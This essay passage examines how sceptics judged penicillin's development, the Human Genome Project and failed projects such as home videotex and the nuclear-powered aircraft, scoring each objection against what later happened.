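By 1938 Florey ran the Dunn School of Pathology at Oxford, where he had hired Chain, a biochemist and refugee from Germany. Chain came across Fleming's paper while searching the literature on antibacterial substances. The mould was already in the building, because Florey's predecessor had once asked Fleming for a sample to test a different idea. According to *Chain reaction*, an article by the auction house Bonhams, Chain began purifying penicillin for scientific reasons, expecting an interesting protein.

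Unlike Fleming or Paine, Florey had chemists and bacteriologists working on the problem together. Norman Heatley, a biochemist, devised a quick, sensitive way to measure how much penicillin a liquid contained. He also solved the main difficulty of extraction. Penicillin moves from acidified broth into an organic solvent, leaving many impurities behind, but long exposure to acid destroys it. Heatley moved it straight from the solvent into clean water, where it was stable. Freeze-drying, then a new technique, turned the solution into a powder that could be stored. *Purification of penicillin* describes how Edward Abraham later removed more impurities by running the material through a column of alumina.

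On 25 May 1940 the group infected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. Those four survived and the other four died, according to *The birth of the antibiotic era* (2016). This is strong evidence for such a small experiment. If four of the eight had been going to die regardless of treatment, the odds against their being exactly the four untreated mice were 69 to 1. The team repeated the experiment with more mice two days later. They were also lucky to have chosen mice, because guinea pigs react badly to penicillin, as Short notes.

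A person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse, so the team had to turn its laboratory into a small factory to make enough of the drug to test on patients. The mould grew only where the broth met the air, and the team grew it in baths, bedpans, milk churns and finally hundreds of specially made ceramic pots. They processed up to 500 litres of filtrate a week, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

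Early in 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection that had reportedly started with a scratch from a rose. He improved dramatically, but the penicillin ran out, even though the team had been recovering it from his urine, and he relapsed and died. They then treated five patients with less advanced infections, which confirmed that the drug worked and did not poison people.

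### Who paid and who declined

The Dunn School was short of money, and Florey applied first to Britain's Medical Research Council. The council saw promise in the work but had little to spend. The Rockefeller Foundation in New York gave sixty times as much. The sums grew with the evidence, as the University of Oxford's figures show:

| Date | Who paid | Sum | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1939 | Medical Research Council | £25 | Starting the research |
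| Early 1940 | Rockefeller Foundation | £1,500 | One year's research |
| 1941 | Rockefeller Foundation | $6,000 | Florey and Heatley's trip to America |
| 1943 | ICI, Britain's largest chemical company | £300,000 | A factory |
| 1942–45 | British government | £1.3 million | A larger factory |
| By 1944 | American industry and government | Nearly $30 million | 14 factories |

Drug companies were harder to persuade. In July 1940 Florey showed his results to two researchers from the Wellcome Laboratories. According to Bio Based Press' *Chemistry vs. bacteria, # 19. The battle of Britain* (2021), they declined because they were busy with vaccines and other war work, thought nobody could scale up the process, and expected chemists to synthesise the drug instead. More visitors came to Oxford in early 1941, but again no British firm began production. Most firms were already fully occupied with government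 contracts, and the drug had barely been tried on patients.

Florey and Heatley flew to the United States that summer. The executives they met worried about building factories before full clinical trials, and about breaking antitrust law if they shared information. Historians disagree on what won them over. The Oxford case study credits a senior federal official who promised to waive the antitrust rules, while Short gives most of the credit to new yield data that a government laboratory released in December 1941. The antitrust worry may have been exaggerated, since Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, cites historians who think the law never really threatened the work. Pfizer also hesitated because penicillin would take up capacity it was using for profitable chemicals.

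Four American companies agreed to take part. The National WWII Museum's *Penicillin fact sheet* (2017) lists Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle, though Short names Abbott instead of Lederle. ICI and another British firm also agreed at almost the same time.

### Tanks or chemistry

From 1941 the Allies could try to get enough penicillin by growing the mould on a huge scale, or by working out the molecule's structure and building it from simpler chemicals, as Bayer had done with Prontosil. Many experts expected synthesis to prove the better method, because the mould gave tiny yields of a contaminated product. Short reports that a gram of crude material cost at least $100 and was only about 5% penicillin, so a pound of the pure drug would have cost roughly $900,000. Estimates fell as yields improved, but they varied widely. Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* (1943) put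 the cost at $18,000 a pound in December 1943, while another estimate from April 1944 was $45,000.

The US government paid for both approaches. For the chemical one, it contracted with eight drug and chemical companies and with Cornell and Michigan universities, while British teams worked on the same problem. The chemists first needed to know the molecule's structure, but they kept getting conflicting results. Early publications had wrongly reported that it contained no sulphur, and the Oxford and American moulds made two slightly different penicillins. In late 1943 Abraham and Chain proposed that the core of the molecule was a ring of four atoms, but Merck's chemists could not confirm it, and X-ray work at Oxford did so only in 1945. Such a ring breaks open easily, which is why penicillin was so fragile and so hard to synthesise.

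A trade newspaper warned in April 1944 that synthesis of penicillin was "not 'just around corner.'" The American government withdrew its support in December 1945, with no practical process in sight. John Sheehan of MIT completed the first full synthesis in 1957. Wartime synthetic penicillin was a false hope in the sense used earlier, although some of the best chemists in the world backed it.

Meanwhile, yields from the mould improved faster than the chemists had expected. USDA's *Penicillin opening the era of antibiotics* reports that after Florey and Heatley reached the department's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, in July 1941, its scientists raised yields tenfold by feeding the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of corn milling. They also found a more productive strain on a cantaloupe from a local market. Most importantly, they pumped air into deep vats so that the mould grew throughout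 the liquid and not just on its surface. Pfizer had used deep tanks to make citric acid from a different mould since 1923, and in 1943 it bought an old ice factory to make penicillin the same way.

Even so, the first results were meagre. By March 1942, according to the USDA, the American companies had made enough for one patient. The usual figures for American output are these, in units of antibacterial strength:

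| Year | American output |
|---|---|
| 1942 | Enough for about 100 patients by the end of the year |
| 1943 | 21 billion units |
| 1944 | About 1.7 trillion units |
| 1945 | 6.8 trillion units, or about 4,000 kg |

Short gives a rate of nine billion units a week for October 1943. This is too high to fit that year's total and may be a monthly figure. British factories had mostly copied Oxford's method, and the Royal Navy grew its mould in empty gin bottles. In 1944 the United States made forty times as much penicillin as Britain.

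### Which of the delays were doubt

| Delay | Main cause | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests penicillin on infected animals, 1929–40 | Neglect | Fleming's doubts, and general doubt about injected germicides |
| Nobody produces a stable, concentrated form, 1929–39 | Technical obstacle | Neglect of Holt's method |
| Paine's cures go unpublished, 1931 | Neglect | Variable broth |
| Oxford looks for funds, 1939–40 | Lack of money | |
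| British firms decline, 1940–41 | Lack of spare capacity in wartime | Doubt about scaling up |
| American firms hesitate, 1941 | Doubt about the financial risk | Fear of antitrust law |
| Supplies stay tiny, 1942–43 | Technical obstacle | |

Neglect and technical difficulty account for about ten years of delay. The companies' doubts caused less than two, and at least some of the British firms would have been too busy to help even if they had been convinced.

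The best evidence that the difficulty was real comes from countries that wanted penicillin badly. The Oxford case study lists France, Germany, Japan, Holland, the USSR and China among those that tried to manufacture it during the war with only the published papers to guide them, but none succeeded on a useful scale.

The line between neglect and doubt is less clear. When Fleming described his work to the Medical Research Club in February 1929, the audience showed no enthusiasm. Some of them may have been sceptics who left no record, privately thinking that such a substance could never work inside the body. But they would have doubted any injected germicide, not just penicillin, and in 1935 Prontosil removed that reason for doubt for most of them. Three more years passed before Chain picked up Fleming's paper. Florey had edited the journal that published it, had heard about Paine's cures,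 and had attended a 1932 meeting where Fleming spoke on penicillin. Nobody has found evidence that Florey held a low opinion of penicillin in those years.

The familiar story of penicillin's discovery took shape after the drug became famous. George, in *Myth about how science progresses is built on a misreading*, dates the first appearance of the contaminated-plate story to 1944, when St Mary's and Oxford were competing for the credit. He describes the early reaction as indifference, and says that development took so long because the work was hard and the drug's potential was not obvious. Newspapers preferred Fleming's accident to years of chemistry by a team, and Florey avoided reporters. Goldsworthy and McFarlane add that people like a quest with a hero and obstacles, which affects what survives retelling. A story in which the establishment opposed Fleming fits that pattern better than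 one in which it was busy with other things.

### What someone could have known earlier

Suppose a research funder had considered penicillin in 1930. The case for it was a published paper showing that it was powerful in the laboratory and harmless to a rabbit. The case against it was that it was unstable and that Fleming had found it took more than four hours to kill staphylococci. Doctors were also reporting impressive cures from other broths, most of which came to nothing. Paine's best results were a few months away and would stay unpublished. Building a factory on this evidence would have been foolish.

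But the funder could have paid for a chemist and some infected mice. Chain later argued that Fleming could easily have injected his filtrate into infected mice and did not think of it. The experiment might have failed because the crude broth was weak, and a failure would have seemed to confirm Fleming's doubts. The reasonable verdict in 1930 was that penicillin was unproven but cheap to test, and there is no sign that anyone considered the question carefully enough to reach it.

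The two researchers from Wellcome had much better evidence in July 1940, because Florey could show them the results with mice. They made two forecasts, and both were wrong. The optimistic one, shared by many of penicillin's supporters, was that chemists would soon synthesise the drug. The other was too pessimistic about scaling up production. They had some excuse, because they had seen only a process that depended on shallow pots, and the British factories that copied it never made much, but they were wrong to judge all possible production by that method. Pfizer had been growing a mould in deep tanks for 17 years, so a fermentation company might have given a different answer. Florey did not ask one until the following summer, when $6,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for him to look for what he called "American mould or yeast raisers."

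## Scoring objections one by one: the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project is a good case for claim-by-claim scoring because its critics left essays, testimony and a file of letters, all written before anyone knew how the project would turn out. By contrast, few people wrote down their doubts about penicillin.

The Human Genome Project aimed to sequence all of human DNA, which meant working out the order of its bases, the four kinds of chemical unit that make up the DNA chain. A full set of human chromosomes holds about three billion bases. Genes are the stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins. Mapping DNA means finding landmarks along it, which is quicker than sequencing but much coarser. The US government expected to spend about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. The money went through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the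 main American funder of medical research, and the Department of Energy, which had long studied how radiation damages genes. The project officially began in October 1990, and its leaders declared it complete in April 2003.

### The opposition, 1986 to 1990

Most biologists first heard the idea in March 1986, when the Nobel laureate Renato Dulbecco argued in *Science* that a full sequence of the human genome would speed up cancer research. Cook-Deegan's *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of his 1994 history *The Gene Wars*, describes a rowdy meeting that June at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Walter Gilbert, who had shared a Nobel Prize for inventing a way to sequence DNA, estimated the cost at a dollar a base, or about $3 billion. Younger scientists saw this as a threat to their own grants. The geneticist David Botstein said that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West this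 way, a millimetre at a time, they would still be in North Dakota. He warned that the project would "indenture all of us, especially the young people," and the audience applauded.

The eminent biologists Robert Weinberg and David Baltimore both objected to the project in *The Scientist*, a magazine for researchers. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, Weinberg, a cancer researcher, expected biologists to overcome the technical problems "in short order" but doubted that the results would be worth having. He said elsewhere that geneticists would be "wading through a sea of drivel." In *A Project Justified by Its Public Relations Value*, Baltimore called the project "a ploy to raise money" and wanted biologists to sequence genes and other promising regions first. He also estimated that the whole job would take 100 years. Three former heads of the Energy Department office that started the project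 concede in *Notes from a Revolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985. The two best-known critics disagreed about whether the project could be done soon, and Weinberg was right.

The planners changed the project in response to the objections. In 1988 a National Research Council panel recommended starting with maps, simpler organisms and better machines. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had warned against "big science" in biology. The agencies put off large-scale human sequencing until it became cheaper. Sceptics had therefore already improved the project that later succeeded, although Gilbert thought the new plan was a step backwards.

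Opposition peaked in 1990. In February, Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to the acting director of NIH that the project was "mediocre science and terrible science policy." He sent copies to about 500 scientists and urged them to protest too. Utz, in *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, counts 55 people from 33 institutions who wrote to NIH.

Those letters came from an organised campaign, so we can't tell from them what share of biologists objected. Many of the writers enclosed Rechsteiner's letter or borrowed its wording, and two professors at the University of Minnesota, Bruce Blazar and Daniel Vallera, sent almost identical texts. Cook-Deegan reports that by mid-July the four offices Rechsteiner had targeted had received thirty or forty letters, four or five to one against the project. The project's supporters then organised letters of their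 own, and by mid-August the numbers for and against were nearly equal.

Several writers claimed to speak for most biologists. John Hildebrand of the University of Arizona sensed that "a very large majority" thought the project a bad idea, and Janet Stavnezer of the University of Massachusetts knew no scientist who thought it a good one. A survey by the University of California at Los Angeles found academic researchers almost evenly divided, with 35 calling the project a worthwhile use of money and 31 disagreeing. Support was stronger in industry (62%), finance (70%) and government (88%). The academic sample was small, but it is better evidence than either set of letters.

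On 11 July 1990 a Senate subcommittee heard from the project's leaders and invited two critics, Rechsteiner and the Harvard microbiologist Bernard Davis. The three former Energy Department officials write that both men testified, but Cook-Deegan, who was there, recalls that the Senate had moved the hearing forward while Rechsteiner was travelling, and that he arrived just after it ended. Davis asked for a review of the project's funding. In a letter to *Science* that month, he and his colleagues put that funding at more than 20% of all other biomedical research, but in his testimony he used 5%, which matches the share of NIH's money for new grants. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose state has one of the Energy Department's genome laboratories, attacked Davis sharply.

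The campaign had little effect on the budget. A House committee cut the NIH request for 1991 from $108 million to $71 million to protect small grants, but its staff learned of the letters only later. The final figure was just under $90 million. In the 1991 policy history *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan still considered the project's future in doubt and saw little sign that opposition was fading.

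### The claims and their scores

The first letter in the file is from Altmann (1990), a Berkeley graduate student who expected "little to no direct medical benefit." The letters contain ten claims that someone could try to check.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The project will overrun its budget and schedule | Wrong |
| About 95% of human DNA does not code for proteins | Right |
| Sequencing that 95% will yield nothing useful | Wrong |
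| The work will be dull | Right for a time |
| Dull work will drive young people out of biology | Wrong |
| The money will come out of individual grants | Right for a time, for about a quarter of it |
| Patients will see little benefit | Right for a time |
| Finding a gene is a long way from curing a disease | Right |
| Biologists should map the genome and hunt for disease genes instead | Right for a time |
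| The same money would do more good as ordinary grants | Impossible to score |

Participants have written most of the project's history, so their accounts need checking against budgets, dates and regulators' decisions. Utz wrote for the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. Even Cook-Deegan, who is often critical, recalls rallying supporters by phone in 1990 when the project's budget was in danger.

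**Cost and schedule.** Rechsteiner warned that the $3 billion budget assumed no delays or overruns, and he imagined the leaders announcing after 15 years that they were "only half-finished." NHGRI reported in 2003 that the project ended two and a half years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page lists spending that rose from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003, a total of $3.8 billion before adjusting for inflation. The inflation figures in Battelle (2011), an economic study by a research organisation in Ohio, imply about $3.1 billion in 1991 dollars. This is higher than NHGRI's figure because Battelle used a different price index and counted the two years before the official start. By either measure, the project came close to its budget.

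The American budget paid for only part of the project. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the Sanger Centre, which produced nearly a third of the finished sequence. The "finished" sequence of 2003 covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, according to NHGRI, but it lacked about 8% of the whole genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines could not read. An international group of researchers published the first gap-free human sequence in 2022 and completed the Y chromosome a year later.

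The $3 billion also bought something different from what the letter-writers expected. Gilbert's price had covered sequencing alone, but the Energy Department says human sequencing took only a small fraction of the actual budget. The money also paid for maps, new machines, software, research on the ethics of genetics, and the genomes of yeast, worms, flies and mice. NHGRI has put the worldwide cost of the first draft of the human sequence at about $300 million.

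**"Junk" DNA.** Kathleen Beckingham of Rice University wrote that 95% of the genome was junk "the sequence of which will yield no useful information." Her percentage was about right, if slightly low, since only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. But she was wrong that the rest would yield nothing useful. The other 98% includes DNA that controls when and where genes are active, and about nine in ten of the common genetic differences that researchers have linked to diseases.

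Biologists still dispute whether most of the genome is junk. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large study of what each part of the genome does, reported biochemical activity in 80% of it. Critics replied that activity is not the same as function. Comparisons between species suggest that natural selection has preserved only about a tenth of human DNA, as biologists would expect if most of the rest does little. Battelle went too far when it wrote that most non-coding DNA "is not junk at all." But even if most of the genome is junk, the sceptics' objection holds only if biologists could have identified the useful parts in advance and skipped the rest, which nobody could have done in 1990.

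John Byers, a zoologist at the University of Idaho, pointed out in his letter that biologists had known the sickle-cell gene for over twenty years and still had no cure. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a sickle-cell treatment that edits a patient's own blood stem cells. It does not repair the sickle-cell gene. Some adults naturally keep making fetal haemoglobin, the form babies have before birth, which protects them from the disease. Researchers scanned many people's genomes for differences linked to this trait and found some of them in BCL11A, a gene that turns fetal haemoglobin off. Casgevy cuts a short piece of DNA that keeps BCL11A active in developing red blood cells. That piece is non-coding DNA, which the letter-writers proposed to leave unread.

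**Dull work and young scientists.** Walter Gabler, who chaired a biochemistry department in Oregon, called much of the sequencing "idiot work." A technician at the Scripps research institute in California complained that the work would teach technicians only one skill. Utz concedes that much of it was repetitive. Rechsteiner's forecast that the project would need "armies of technicians" was accurate until automatic sequencing machines took over more of the work in the late 1990s.

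The writers expected this to drive young people out of biology and worsen a shortage of scientists. But by 1998 a National Research Council committee was worried that American universities were training more new life scientists than there were research posts for them, and it recommended that the number of graduate students stop growing. The sequences also changed some critics' minds. Elke Jordan, the genome centre's deputy director, who answered the letters, recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* (2026) that once data on simpler organisms came out, everyone began lobbying for their favourite organism to be next. She admits that the critics were "partly right" that the project would change biology. Stavnezer told Utz that the project had been "a most important and wonderful project."

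**Money from individual grants.** The people who raised this objection were in real difficulty. Samuel Cukierman, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, wrote that NIH could not fund his proposal despite its outstanding score. Like Rechsteiner, many writers divided $200 million a year by $200,000 per grant and calculated that 1,000 grants would be lost.

Cook-Deegan traces most of the squeeze on new grants to causes other than the genome project. NIH grants had grown longer, from an average of 3.3 years in 1982 to 4.3 in 1990, and their average yearly cost had almost doubled, to $208,000. Payments on existing grants rose from 67% of the NIH budget in 1985 to 76% in 1990, which left less for new ones. The share of applications that won funding fell from a third to a quarter. The genome centre's 1990 budget of $59.5 million was less than 1% of the NIH total.

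He also estimated how much genetics funding the project had displaced. Genome research at NIH came under the institute that funds basic genetics until it got its own centre. If that institute's genetics budget had grown as fast as the rest of NIH from 1987, it would have reached about $255 million in 1992. It was actually $229.5 million, and the genome centre received another $104.9 million. So the project took about $25 million a year from ordinary genetics, enough for about 120 grants at the average cost in 1990, and brought in about $80 million that NIH would not otherwise have had. The loss to basic genetics was largest in 1990, at almost $29 million, and its budget recovered from 1991.

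Later budgets are also evidence against the sceptics' view. Congress doubled NIH's funding between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.7 billion to $27 billion, and around 30% of grant applications succeeded in those years. In 2003 the genome project took 1.4% of the NIH budget. Success rates fell to about 20% by 2006, but the project had ended by then.

The writers were closer to the truth about who would get the genome money. Byers expected it to go to large laboratories in a few elite places. Utz replies that individual laboratories did most of the sequencing, largely on ordinary grants. This is misleading, because about twenty centres produced the 2001 draft and five of them did most of the work.

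**Medical benefit.** In June 2000 President Clinton announced the first draft and said it would revolutionise the "diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." Marketplace's *The most significant economic event of the past decade* (2010) reports that the economist Mike Mandel gave that title to the project's failure, so far, to produce medically useful results. The same year, a Boston team checked 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease against the health of 19,000 women over 12 years, and found that the variants did not help predict who would fall ill. Francis Collins, who had led the project, also wrote that year that its effects on medical practice had so far been modest. Anyone who had predicted in 1990 that the project would do little for patients within twenty years was right.

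The claim gradually became wrong. Doctors now routinely sequence tumours to help choose cancer drugs and sequence the genomes of newborns with unexplained illnesses. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They had sequenced his DNA soon after birth, found the faulty letter, and within about six months designed and made a gene-editing treatment for him alone. He improved, although doctors do not yet know how long the benefit will last. Treatments like this and Casgevy are still rare, and Clinton's prediction about "most, if not all" diseases remains far from true.

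The other medical claim has held up throughout. Blazar and Vallera both wrote that knowing a faulty gene's location or product does not guarantee a treatment. Biologists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, but a drug combination that helps most patients did not come on the market until 2019. The project greatly shortened the search for genes, but developing a treatment still took decades.

**Targeted gene-hunting.** The most constructive critics proposed an alternative to sequencing the whole genome. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would be "a much more sensible beginning" to locate and sequence the parts related to disease. Many of the letters cite the genes for cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which biologists had just found using maps, without sequencing the whole genome.

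This was good advice about where to begin, and the project largely followed it. Its first five-year plan called for maps and only ten million bases of continuous sequence, 0.3% of the human genome. Large-scale human sequencing did not begin until the late 1990s. But stopping there would have been a mistake, because targeted hunts could be very slow even for a disease caused by a single gene. Researchers linked Huntington's disease to a region of chromosome 4 in 1983 but did not find the gene until 1993. For common conditions such as diabetes, where many genes each have a small effect, biologists did not know where to look. They had found fewer than 100 disease genes by 1990 and more than 1,400 by 2003. By 2011, according to the geneticist Eric Lander, quoted by Battelle, they had found about 2,850 genes for rare inherited diseases and about 1,100 places in the genome that affect common ones.

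### What the $796 billion measures

The last claim in the table mattered most to the letter-writers. David Shalloway of Pennsylvania State University put a number on it, suspecting that the project would return at least ten times less per dollar than the research NIH was already funding. To check this, we would have to know what researchers would have discovered with the thousands of grants that went unfunded.

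Defenders often answer with Battelle's estimate. In a 2011 study, Battelle calculated that the government had invested $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, and that the project and the industry that followed had generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010. That is $141 of output for each 2010 dollar invested. Gitlin, a policy analyst at NHGRI, repeated the ratio on the institute's website, and President Obama cited the study in his 2013 State of the Union address.

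Battelle used an input-output model, which traces how money passes from one industry to another. The model adds up direct spending, such as a laboratory's budget or a company's output, what suppliers spend to meet that demand, and what employees spend from their wages. Each of these three layers came to about $265 billion. Most of the direct layer came from outside the project. Battelle included employment at genomics companies it had identified, federal genomics research after 2003, and a rising share of drug companies' research budgets, from 3% in 2004 to 20% in 2010. The project's own spending accounted for $16.8 billion of the $796 billion total, or about 2%.

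Economists raised several objections to Battelle's estimate of the project's economic impact. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* quotes Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University, who said that the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome "aren't the benefits, those are the costs." Battelle's model would have shown a larger benefit if the same work had taken twice as many people. In *Did the human genome project really have a trillion dollar impact?* (2013), the economist Julia Lane says that Battelle credited the original investment with every economic activity that had any link to the genome. Morrow's *The Payoff of Big Science* notes that scientists had made many of the discoveries Battelle listed years before even a rough sequence existed. One was the cancer drug Herceptin, which American regulators approved in 1998.

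Battelle also divided output from all later research and industry by the cost of the project alone. Including the federal follow-on research raises the investment to $12.8 billion and lowers the ratio from 141 to about 62. Output is also a generous measure, because it counts a chemical when a supplier sells it and again in the price of the test that uses it. Battelle (2013), an update of the study, reports $65 billion of output for 2012 but only $31 billion of gross domestic product, which leaves out this double counting. According to The Scientist, the update raised total output to $965 billion and the ratio to 178. But Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution* puts federal spending on genomics over the period at $14.5 billion, which gives a ratio of about 67.

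The studies' sponsors stood to benefit from a large estimate. The charitable foundation of Life Technologies, which sells sequencing equipment, paid for the first study. United for Medical Research, which lobbies for NIH funding, commissioned the second with a contribution from Life Technologies. The sponsors' interest doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, and Bruce Weinberg called the method conventional and reasonably done "for what it is."

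Even a perfect version of the calculation would not answer the letter-writers, because it does not compare the project with other uses of the money. Battelle's model treated the project's spending as general research and development, with each dollar producing $2.98 of output. University laboratories working on ordinary grants would fall into the same category, so by the same calculation Rechsteiner's 1,000 grants would also have turned $200 million into about $600 million of output, whatever they discovered. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the study, told Drake that the team had not tried to address the sceptics' main question, which was what else the money might have done.

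None of these economists thought the project was worthless. Bruce Weinberg called its value "unquestionable" but said that nobody could yet put a dollar figure on it.

### Would sequencing have come anyway?

Bernard Davis argued in 1990 that biologists would map and sequence the genome without an organised project, by working as they always had. If he was right, the project deserves credit only for the years it saved and for any difference it made to how people could use the results.

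Washington University in St. Louis' *Failing to imagine the consequences of the Human Genome Project* gives the project much more credit. It says that without the project there would be no genome-wide searches for disease genes, no analysis of ancient DNA and no CRISPR-based gene therapies. The university ran one of the main sequencing centres. Its claim holds only if nobody else would have sequenced the genome. But the paper does identify a real mistake by the critics, who thought of the sequence as data to interpret, when many of its uses came from new methods that need a reference sequence for comparison.

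Celera, a private company founded in 1998, is the best evidence for Davis's view. Its leader, Craig Venter, promised to sequence the genome within three years, and in June 2000 Celera and the public project jointly announced their first drafts. So by the late 1990s investors were willing to pay for sequencing. But Celera used the public project's data alongside its own, and the Energy Department had provided some of Celera's initial support. Celera's success suggests that sequencing would probably have come without the public project, perhaps several years later, though nobody can say how many.

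Cheap sequencing would have taken longer to arrive if everyone had waited for it, which weakens the objection that the Human Genome Project came too early. NHGRI's figures put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, so a patient funder could have had the same sequence for very little. But the project created much of the early demand for faster machines, and the firms that later cut costs most sharply built on the project, with grants from NHGRI.

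The clearest difference between the two efforts was in access. In 1996 the public project's scientists agreed to release their data rapidly, and anyone could use it. Celera sold subscriptions and restricted what buyers could do with its data. The restrictions on genes that Celera sequenced first lasted at most about two years, until the public project sequenced them too. Even so, the economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30%, compared with genes that were in the public domain from the start. If only private companies had sequenced the genome, the restrictions would have covered more genes and probably lasted longer.

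## Comparable projects that failed as the sceptics said

The personal computer, penicillin and the Human Genome Project all succeeded, so they are only examples of doubters being wrong. Biologists warned that the genome project would overrun, and it finished early, which may suggest that such warnings mean little. Testing that requires a similar project from about the same period that drew similar warnings and then failed. If the two sets of warnings read alike, their wording could not have helped anyone at the time tell which project would fail.

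Home videotex and the early personal computer are the closest match, because companies sold them to the same households in the same years. Like the genome project, the American nuclear-powered aircraft was a government programme of about fifteen years that eminent scientists thought premature. Synthetic fuels resemble penicillin, because in each case a government in an emergency paid companies for plants they hesitated to build alone. The last two pairs are looser matches because the projects were decades apart.

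### Home videotex

Videotex sent pages of text and simple pictures from a central computer over the telephone line to a screen at home. Britain's Post Office opened its Prestel service in 1979, and American newspaper companies followed, partly out of fear that computers would make newspapers obsolete. Knight-Ridder launched Viewtron in Florida in October 1983, and Times Mirror, which owned the *Los Angeles Times*, launched Gateway in California the next year.

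*The Videotex Debacle* (American Journalism Review, 1994), by the former managing editor of Gateway, quotes a June 1981 *Business Week* report that hundreds of companies were "confident that videotex will be big business" by 1990. Poynter (2003) cites a Booz, Allen & Hamilton forecast that by the mid-1990s home information systems would be a $10 billion business and electronic retailing a $50 to $60 billion one.

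The obvious objection was that households would not pay. The *Economist* ran the headline "Prestel—Who'll Buy?", and Viewtron's first terminals cost $900 and could be used only for that service. Times Mirror had tested Gateway in 300 households without charging them, so the test did not show whether people would pay. When the company began charging, some bills passed $50 a month and about 60% of subscribers left every month, a rate that would leave about six in a hundred after three months. Subscribers complained that the service tied up the telephone and that advertisers' logos loaded too slowly.

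Both companies then tried selling to people who already owned a computer. Viewtron grew from about 3,000 subscribers to more than 20,000 in its last six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986), but it still made no profit. Gateway had fewer potential customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service* reports that only about a million American computer owners had modems, at most 6% of them in Gateway's area. About 2,000 of those 60,000 people at most signed up. Both services closed in 1986. Knight-Ridder had lost $50 million, and the industry as a whole had lost at least $100 million.

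The same technology, videotex, thrived in France because the state telephone company gave households free terminals. *A capsule history of online news and information systems* (Carlson, 1999) records that a single French newspaper was receiving 180,000 videotex calls a day in 1986. Sceptics were therefore right that Americans would not pay these prices for this service, but wrong if they concluded that people had no use for a screen of news and services at home.

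### The nuclear-powered aircraft

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel and blows it out of the back. From 1946 the US Air Force paid for research on replacing the flame with a nuclear reactor, which would let a bomber stay in the air for days and reach any target from American soil. The air would either pass through the reactor (the "direct cycle") or be heated by liquid metal that carried heat from the reactor to the engine (the "indirect cycle"). Either way, the aircraft had to lift enough shielding to protect its crew from the reactor's radiation.

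Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes the early dispute over nuclear-powered aircraft. The Air Force said in 1947 that it could fly one within five years. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists thought that schedule close to lunacy, and wanted research on reactors and heat-resistant materials before any flight plans. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a panel of experts at MIT, expected the work to take fifteen years and at least a billion dollars. The panel also warned that guided missiles might make the bomber obsolete by then, and that any crash would leave the site uninhabitable. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a timeline of the programme, gives the panel's estimate as 15 to 20 years and $2 billion.

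The panel also saw "a strong probability" that some version of nuclear flight was achievable. The Air Force quoted that sentence, while the programme's critics quoted the one about crashes.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, or GAO, later compiled a history of the programme that makes it possible to follow the promised date of the first nuclear-powered flight. With the Air Force's 1947 forecast added, it runs like this:

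| When | Who set the date | First nuclear flight | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Air Force | About 1952 | 5 |
| 1952 | Air Force | Late 1956 | 4½ |
| 1955 | General Electric, the main engine contractor | Second half of 1960 | 5 |
| 1957 | Air Force | Late 1963 or 1964 | 6½ or more |
| 1960 | The programme's own office | Mid-1965 | 5 |

In the winter of 1955–56 General Electric ran a jet engine on nuclear heat alone, on the ground in Idaho, although the reactor gave off more gamma radiation than expected and so needed more shielding. But sceptics had turned from asking whether a nuclear aircraft could fly to asking whether it would be useful. Charles Wilson, Eisenhower's first Secretary of Defense, said that even if everything worked, it would be "a bum airplane." In 1959 the Pentagon's research director concluded that most of the $900 million spent had gone on short cuts to an early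 flight, and very little on a better reactor. He said the project was still at least four years from an aircraft that "can just barely fly."

President Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft programme on 28 March 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, he said the possibility of a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote" and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. By GAO's count, the government had spent $1,040 million without building a prototype.

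The builders disputed this verdict. L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) reports that supporters in 1961 promised a flight in 1963 for under $200 million, and that General Electric challenged both of Kennedy's claims. Aviation Week (1963) interpreted GAO's findings as showing that constant reviews and changes of direction had doomed the project. GAO did criticise them, but it deliberately did not judge whether the changes were justified. Several were made because reviewers found that no available material could meet the Air Force's requirements, so the technical problem was partly responsible for the instability.

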